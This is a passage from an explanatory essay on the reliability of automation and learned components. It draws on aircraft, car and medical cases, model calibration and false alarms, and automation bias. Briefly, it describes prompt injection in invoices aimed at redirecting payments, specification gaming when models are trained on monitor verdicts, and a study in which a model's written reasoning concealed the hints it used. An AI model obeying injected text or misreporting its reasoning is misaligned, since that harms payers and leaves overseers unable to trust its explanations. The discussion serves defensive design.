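The joint failure rate is about 100 times higher than it would be if the channels failed independently, and nearly all of the joint failures come from the shared cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third channel exposed to the same glare would barely change the rate, while cutting the shared fraction of failures to 1 percent would reduce joint failures to about one in 90,000.

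Shared failures also limit the benefit of letting separately written programs vote. The best-known evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

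Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Yet in some tests eight programs failed on the same input. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of seeing eight fail together even once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the paper's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

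Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The study is limited because it covered one problem and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability that aircraft need. Separate versions may still be worth having, because Hatton found, in later work cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), that they can improve reliability in practice even when their failures are related.

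The idea has become popular again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

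*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models more often give the same answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a direct link between the models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

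Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys, because well-informed models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong. This could also explain part of the link with accuracy. The figures come from exam questions, so they can't be applied directly to cameras. A camera and a radar respond to different physical signals, so they are more likely to fail separately than two networks that share a camera. Even so, both can depend on training data that leave out the same kind of scene.

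### Run-time assurance, step by step

Engineers call the full arrangement run-time assurance. It consists of the learned component, a monitor, a switch and a fallback that engineers can verify by ordinary means. One of the two examples that Sharifi and colleagues use is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline as it taxis along a runway. The system could work as follows:

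1. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the steering software acts on that estimate.
2. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to stray more than 5 metres from the line.
3. If so, the switch cuts off the network's output.
4. The fallback brings the aircraft to a stop.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Let $d$ be the distance from the line in metres, $v$ the speed at which the aircraft is drifting away from it, and $t$ the time the fallback needs. A simple monitor switches over when

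$$d + vt \ge 5.$$

If the aircraft drifts at 0.5 metres per second and needs 2 seconds to stop, the monitor must act when the deviation $d$ reaches 4 metres to keep it within 5. Engineers can verify this rule, the switch and the fallback without verifying the network. But the monitor must get $d$ from another source, such as satellite positioning, because a wrong estimate from the network would affect both the steering and the monitor.

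Sharifi and colleagues use a more elaborate monitor. It uses the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distances from the line and conditions such as cloud cover to predict a range of possible distances over the next few moments. It then acts on the pessimistic end of that range. They tested four forecasting models in simulations of taxiing and of a car keeping to its lane, and concluded that the method was effective. Of the four, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately.

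These forecasting models are also neural networks, so engineers can't verify this monitor as they could the simple rule. The monitor may catch many failures that the rule would catch too late. But Sharifi and colleagues trained it on simulated runs, and a real scene that causes the steering network to err could also be unlike anything in the monitor's training data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still called for more research on real-time monitoring.

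### Safety nets

The check can be exact if engineers already know the right answer for every input they need to cover. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. As with ACAS Xu, each system starts from a large table that gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of situations. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce each table, ran them on every grid point, and stored the correct advice for the points the networks got wrong in a second, much smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the software looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

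The turning system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the climbing system has nine with about 4 million each. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right. The combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turning and more than ten times smaller for climbing. It matches the original table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, because a less accurate network only needs a larger safety net.

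Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, though, and the guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions by proving that the network agreed with the table throughout each one, but only for a reduced problem with fixed aircraft speeds. Both versions require a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for camera images.

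### When run-time assurance fails

A monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to detect whether a pedestrian is there, which is the same problem engineers trained the detector to solve. Lidar and radar offer a simpler check for solid objects, as in Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to brake for any obstacle. But a car that brakes for every lidar return might brake for a drifting plastic bag.

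A safe fallback can be just as hard to find. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

Even rare false alarms can cause frequent unnecessary stops. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the car will brake unnecessarily about every three hours. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Uber's one-second delay was a compromise of this kind.

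### Language-model outputs passed to other software

Programs increasingly act on text from language models. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and pass the supplier, account number and amount to a payments program. The defences against a bad sensor work fairly well here. The program can reject a total that doesn't match the individual items, check the account against the company's own records and require approval for large payments. If an invoice fails any of these tests, it goes to a clerk, and a late payment usually does little harm.

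These checks would miss a plausible mistake, such as confusing two real suppliers. Asking a second model to confirm the answer may not help much if the two models tend to make the same errors. Checking the answer against the original purchase order gives better evidence because the order doesn't depend on a model's reading of the invoice.

An invoice can also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to mislead the model, such as an instruction to send the money to a different account. Vanes have no real equivalent, because birds damage them only by accident. The injected text could also mislead a second model, but the payments program would still reject an account that isn't in the company's records.

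Other outputs are harder to check. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a document or that code runs, but it can't easily determine whether a summary is fair. If the model can also delete files or send messages, a mistake may cause damage before anyone reviews it. Companies can limit that damage by having the model work on a copy of the files and holding its messages for approval.

If developers train the model on a monitor's verdicts, they invite specification gaming, so they need to keep some checks out of training.

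## Telling the operator that the automation is degraded or failing

When a monitor cuts off a component, or a component gets worse at its job, a person may have to take over or at least be more careful. That person needs a warning. A system may have to announce four different states, each of which calls for a different response:

| State | Example for a car's pedestrian detector | Useful response |
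|---|---|---|
| Failed | The camera cable breaks and no images arrive | Stop using the system |
| Degraded | Dirt covers part of the lens | Slow down and clean the lens |
| Outside its operational design domain | Every part works, but the car has left the lit streets it was built for | Drive manually until conditions change |
| Uncertain about one output | A distant shape has a 55% chance of being a person | Be careful about that shape |

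The states can overlap. Thick fog degrades the camera's images and may also put the car outside its design domain.

### Warnings that failed in older systems

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an AOA DISAGREE alert, which tells pilots when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the display software turned the alert on only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the alert was not necessary for safety and put off the repair until 2020. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

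The alert would not have mentioned MCAS, so nobody can say whether it would have saved the Lion Air flight, but it could have helped a day earlier. Indonesian investigators noted that because the alert never appeared, the previous crew could not report it, and the mechanics lacked a clue that pointed to the miscalibrated vane. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) summarises an analysis by Skraaning and colleagues, who considered it a crucial factor in both crashes that pilots had no displays showing what the automation was doing.

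On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. The cockpit displays showed consequences such as the autopilot disconnecting, but no clear message about the cause. French investigators listed the lack of a clear message among the factors in the accident. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The software was designed to reject angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the vanes need airflow to work. The warning therefore returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, which increased the measured speed, and stopped when he raised the nose again.

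When that warning was silent, the pilots had no way to tell whether there was no stall or no valid data. A display that separates "no fault found" from "unable to check" would remove the ambiguity.

The operators in the 2003 blackout also received no warning that their alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working at 2:14 p.m., but the control room did not realise until about 3:42, after other companies had phoned to report failing lines. The company's computer staff had received automatic messages that servers were down but did not tell the operators. The standard remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends every few seconds while it is working. A separate device raises an alarm when the signal stops.

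All of these remedies work for learned components, but only when the failure produces a sign that ordinary software can detect. A heartbeat can reveal that a camera has stopped working or that the server running a language model has crashed, and a carmaker can test every warning on every version of the car it sells.

### Confident errors from working parts

Conventional automation can often detect a lost input, such as a broken wire. A learned model can return a wrong answer even when every part is working, so there is no such fault to detect.

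The way classifiers calculate confidence makes this worse. Suppose a network sorts objects into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It gives each class a score $z_i$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 8, 2 and 1 give "pedestrian" a probability of 99.7%. The formula only compares the scores with one another, so if the picture shows a postbox, or only glare, the three probabilities still add up to 100%, and one may still be close to 100%. Most detectors have an extra class for "none of these", but the network learns that class from examples too.

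A model's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. If a detector marks 1,000 boxes as pedestrians with 90% confidence and 900 of them really are pedestrians, it is calibrated at that level. If only 750 are, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To summarise a whole test, engineers group the answers by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

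$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$ percentage points.

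Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern image networks were overconfident and that a simple repair called temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number before applying softmax. Engineers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on images kept out of training. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence in "pedestrian" from 99.7% to 92.6%. The network's answer stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

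The repair is reliable only for images like those used to choose the number. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on images with increasing amounts of distortion, such as blur and noise. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, even for networks that had been well calibrated on clean images. A network's confidence is therefore least reliable when its images are badly distorted, which is also when a driver most needs a warning.

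Good overall calibration can hide poor night-time performance, just as a low overall miss rate can. Suppose the detector reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 boxes, and 760 of the 800 daytime boxes and 140 of the 200 night-time boxes are right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, because 900 of the 1,000 boxes are right, but for someone who drives only at night it is right 70% of the time. Calibration also does not guarantee that an operator can use confidence to decide which answers to check. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

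### Unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, however confident the model is about them. A detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises a warning when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence. Other scores use the network's internal activity, for example by measuring how far it is from the activity that training images produce.

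Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that even models trained to estimate the probability of an image could fail badly at recognizing unfamiliar images. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

Researchers usually report the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, one of the stronger methods reached about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training photographs, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 78% when they showed new categories that resembled the familiar ones. Newer methods have done somewhat better. The harder comparison is closer to what a car needs, because an unusual wheelchair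 resembles the training photographs far more than a close-up of a brick wall does.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. A network may correctly recognise a pedestrian in snow even if its training data included no snow, and may miss one on an ordinary street of a kind that appears thousands of times in that data. A warning about unfamiliar conditions is therefore more useful for indicating that a system has left its design domain than for judging a single output.

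For single outputs, the model can abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person or another system. Suppose an error costs $C_e$, a referral costs $C_a$, and the model's answer is right with probability $p$. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_a, \quad\text{so when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

If misreading a scan is 20 times as bad as asking a radiologist, the program should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. This rule requires good calibration. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, each one is on average as bad as four referrals, and the program should have referred them all. The rule also requires someone who can take over in time, which is harder to arrange for a car on a motorway that must act within a second than for a hospital scan that can wait until the afternoon.

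### Why most warnings may be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings when the problem is rare. Suppose a camera is degraded in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 cases it will give about one true warning and 100 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is right is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098,$$

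or about 1%. Catching every degraded camera would barely change this figure, because nearly all the warnings come from the 9,999 healthy cases. For half the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

Engineers could require two detectors to agree. If each had the same error rates and their errors were independent, about half of the joint warnings would be right. But two detectors that examine the same image will often be wrong together. Using the detector where problems are common may help more. If a weather service reports fog in the area where the car is driving, and one case in ten there is degraded, the same detector's warnings are right 92% of the time.

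The harm from false warnings depends on what the system does with them. If a warning only makes the car wash its camera, 100 unnecessary washes do little harm, but if each warning interrupts the driver, the driver may stop taking them seriously. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The experiment didn't include alarms that were true only 1% of the time, but the result suggests that people would ignore most such warnings, including the one in 100 that is true.

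The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85% and 99% of alarms from medical devices required no action. Staff had sometimes turned the volume down or switched alarms off. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, and 80 of them ended in death.

People may also do something dangerous to stop a warning. In December 2014 the captain of Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 responded to a series of warnings by resetting a flight computer in mid-air. Hora de Carvalho recounts that this disconnected the autopilot and other systems, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they were not prepared to fly by hand.

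Frequent false alarms don't always make operators slower or less likely to respond. Wickens and colleagues studied air traffic controllers' responses to nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions and reported in 2009 that almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly. They had a radar picture and could check each alert for themselves, which a driver can't easily do with a warning about the car's own perception.

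### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a warning system of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

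The evaluation ended in March 2026 with nine crashes listed, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

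A late warning does little good in these conditions. Suppose fog limits the view to 60 metres and a car is travelling at 30 metres a second, about 67 mph. A stopped vehicle comes into view two seconds before impact. Even if the car immediately braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 64 metres to stop. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before any obstacle is visible.

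Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, so the true number may be higher. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, on the same day it closed the evaluation. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents that may be related. The agency is concerned about both the original software and the update.

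NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It also mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers. Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, such as too many false alarms. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes true ones easier to miss.

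Several of the questions match the calculations above. NHTSA asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and for counts of true and false positives and negatives. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long the alert takes after that, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. Without the counts, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's detector is insensitive or Tesla set the threshold high to avoid false alarms.

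The request also covers what Tesla told the public, such as a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have no reason to think that glare or dust could take the car outside its design domain, and the alert has to correct that belief in a few seconds.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on alert thresholds and on reducing false alarms. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) shows the investigation still at the engineering-analysis stage in mid-October, with no resulting recall. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not made a final finding that the system is defective.

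### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

Software can read the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word, but most users see only what the model writes, such as "I'm 90% sure". The model generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the figure may not match how often it is right.

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, had to state their confidence in each answer. The models tested at its release answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly but usually stated high confidence, with calibration errors above 70%. These results exaggerate the problem, because the exam included only questions that leading models had already got wrong. Later models also do much better on such questions. Yoon and colleagues reported in May 2025 that models trained to reason at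 length before answering were better calibrated than comparable models without that training in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in September 2025 that ordinary scoring teaches models to guess. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" never rewards abstaining. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of factual questions:

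| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. The researchers proposed telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to gain

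$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points by answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a level of 90%, an error costs nine points, so guessing no longer pays. This gives the model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Users may also misread confidence that is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues reported in January 2025 that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal probabilities, people became better at judging which answers to believe. Kim and colleagues published an experiment in 2024 in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases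 such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less likely to agree with it and were right more often, though they still accepted some of its mistakes.

An agent's confidence in each step of a long task can be misleading even when it is well calibrated. If an agent takes 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. A developer could make the agent ask for approval whenever its confidence falls below 99.9%, but the agent would then interrupt the user constantly, mostly over steps that were fine.

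## Relying on people to notice and correct the machine

A warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. Boeing counted on pilots to respond in time if MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake. Companies that install learned components often similarly assume that a driver, doctor or programmer will catch the model's mistakes.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter design requirements. Boeing rated an erroneous MCAS activation "major". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* attributes this partly to Boeing's belief that pilots could react within four seconds. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions Boeing made: pilots would readily recognise the problem, need no exceptional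 skill or strength, immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed all four, and Boeing used them for every model it built.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real failure. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots felt a heavier column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. They did not simulate the false vane reading that would cause such an activation. On the real flights, that reading also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall. The crews had to identify the trim problem amid these alarms.

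None of the three crews who faced the failure responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew switched the trim motor off, then on again, then off for good, and landed safely. The Lion Air crew who crashed the next day repeatedly countered MCAS, which activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Shortly before impact, they seem to have restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS activated again.

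Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. In late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found the test mentioned in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but Boeing could not find any record of telling the FAA. One slow response doesn't show how often pilots would be slow, but it was a good reason to test more of them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing left MCAS as it was, even assuming that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

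In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond correctly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond, and standards for displays that tell pilots which action to take first. A carmaker could follow the same advice by simulating glare, together with all the alerts it sets off, and timing how long ordinary drivers take to respond. But the carmaker can only simulate failures it knows about, and it probably doesn't know all the ways a learned component can fail.

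### Why automation weakens its own backup

The general problem is much older than the 737 MAX. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which are mostly rare and difficult.

The operator also loses the practice needed for those tasks. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching may perform like a beginner. People also find knowledge harder to recall if they rarely use it. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

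Better automation can improve safety by less than its own error rate suggests. Suppose a component makes one error in 1,000 decisions and its operator catches 90% of them, leaving one uncaught error in 10,000 decisions. A new version makes one error in 10,000 decisions, but the operator, now out of practice, catches only half of them. That leaves one uncaught error in 20,000 decisions, so the system's error rate has only halved although the component's has fallen tenfold.

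Bainbridge's paper relied mostly on argument, with examples from process plants and cockpits, but there is now some evidence of the same effect in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

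### What a person needs in order to take over

People can serve as a fallback only if they have enough time, knowledge, authority and attention, and a shortage of any one of these can cause a failure.

A person needs enough time to notice the problem, work out what it is and act on it. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. She argued that if engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

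Operators need to know what the process is doing at that moment as well as how it works in general. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who has to take over from an automated car has no time to do this.

Authority means that the person can override the machine without losing something else they need. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to move the stabilizer by hand.

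Attention is the hardest of the four to maintain. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was looking down when she needed to brake.

Bainbridge's remedies include a period of manual control in every shift, practice in simulators, and automation that fails obviously. Manual control and simulator practice also work for learned components. Making failures obvious is harder because a model's wrong answers often look like its right ones.

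### When failures are hard to describe and keep moving

A pilot could have learned MCAS's main weakness in one sentence: if the angle-of-attack vane reads too high, MCAS will push the nose down when it shouldn't. People who supervise a learned component also need to know when it fails, but there may be no short description to give them. A list of a pedestrian detector's past mistakes may not suggest any rule that a driver could remember.

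People may not be able to learn from experience which situations the machine gets wrong, either. If a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, a typical driver sees about one a year. The manufacturer may update the software several times in that year, and each update can change which situations cause mistakes.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor caught every error the old version made, their joint decisions were always right. With the new version, up to 2% of those decisions are wrong, because the errors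 are in predictions she has stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with a game. Online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also pay to have the right answer worked out, which left them with nothing for that object. Always accepting therefore earned

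$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$$

cents on average, and workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

After 75 objects, some workers received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. One group earned more after an update that introduced no new errors. Their Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares, for example. For another group, Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. Those workers did worse than people who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn the pattern of its errors.

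Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible to the extent that it keeps the old version's right answers. The score is the share of those answers that are still right. Using the earlier notation, where $R$ is the share of all cases that an update breaks, it equals

$$C = 1 - \frac{R}{1 - e_{\text{old}}}.$$

One study found that ordinary retraining doesn't ensure that a model keeps most of its predecessor's right answers. A retrained model for predicting deaths in hospital was better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but it kept only 40% of the answers the old model had got right. Its training set had grown by an unusually large amount, from 200 examples to 5,000, so a routine update would probably lose fewer of them. Penalizing new errors during training raised that share, at first with little loss of accuracy.

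The game was also easier than most real work. The errors followed a simple pattern, and workers learned after every object whether they had been right, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks, if ever.

### Trials with doctors and programmers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Qazi and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the other doctors scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

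The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the advice. But it suggests that training in AI is not enough to make people catch its mistakes.

Experience gives people some protection against following a machine's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

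AI assistance may prevent programmers from developing that experience. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when reviewing what an AI has written. The trial covered a single session, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare after months of work.

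### Whether explanations help

MCAS had no way to show the pilots why it was moving the stabilizer. A language model can answer questions about its advice, and its answers might give people the knowledge they lack. The NTSB wanted displays that help pilots diagnose a failure, and a system that can answer such questions seems like a more capable version of those displays.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice and correct a model's errors. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, they still scored 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy, and the difference between the two results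 could have been chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians that the advice was unreliable.

Written explanations can make people less likely to catch a model's errors. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

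Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's errors easier to see, but not when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. A doctor can check a quoted test result against the patient's record in seconds, but judging a page of plausible reasoning may take as long as making the diagnosis.

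A model's explanation may also differ from the real reason for its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a user who read the reasoning would have had a false idea of how the model reached its answer, and so of when it might fail.

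### Tesla's recall over driver attention

Drivers can often see what to do without understanding the machine. For example, a driver who is watching the road can see a parked fire engine without knowing why the car failed to detect it. When drivers don't catch such errors, the main problem is inattention, and regulators have tried to make a manufacturer keep drivers attentive.

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, while the driver is supposed to supervise constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside about half, for instance because they had too little data or another driver was at fault. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

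- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.

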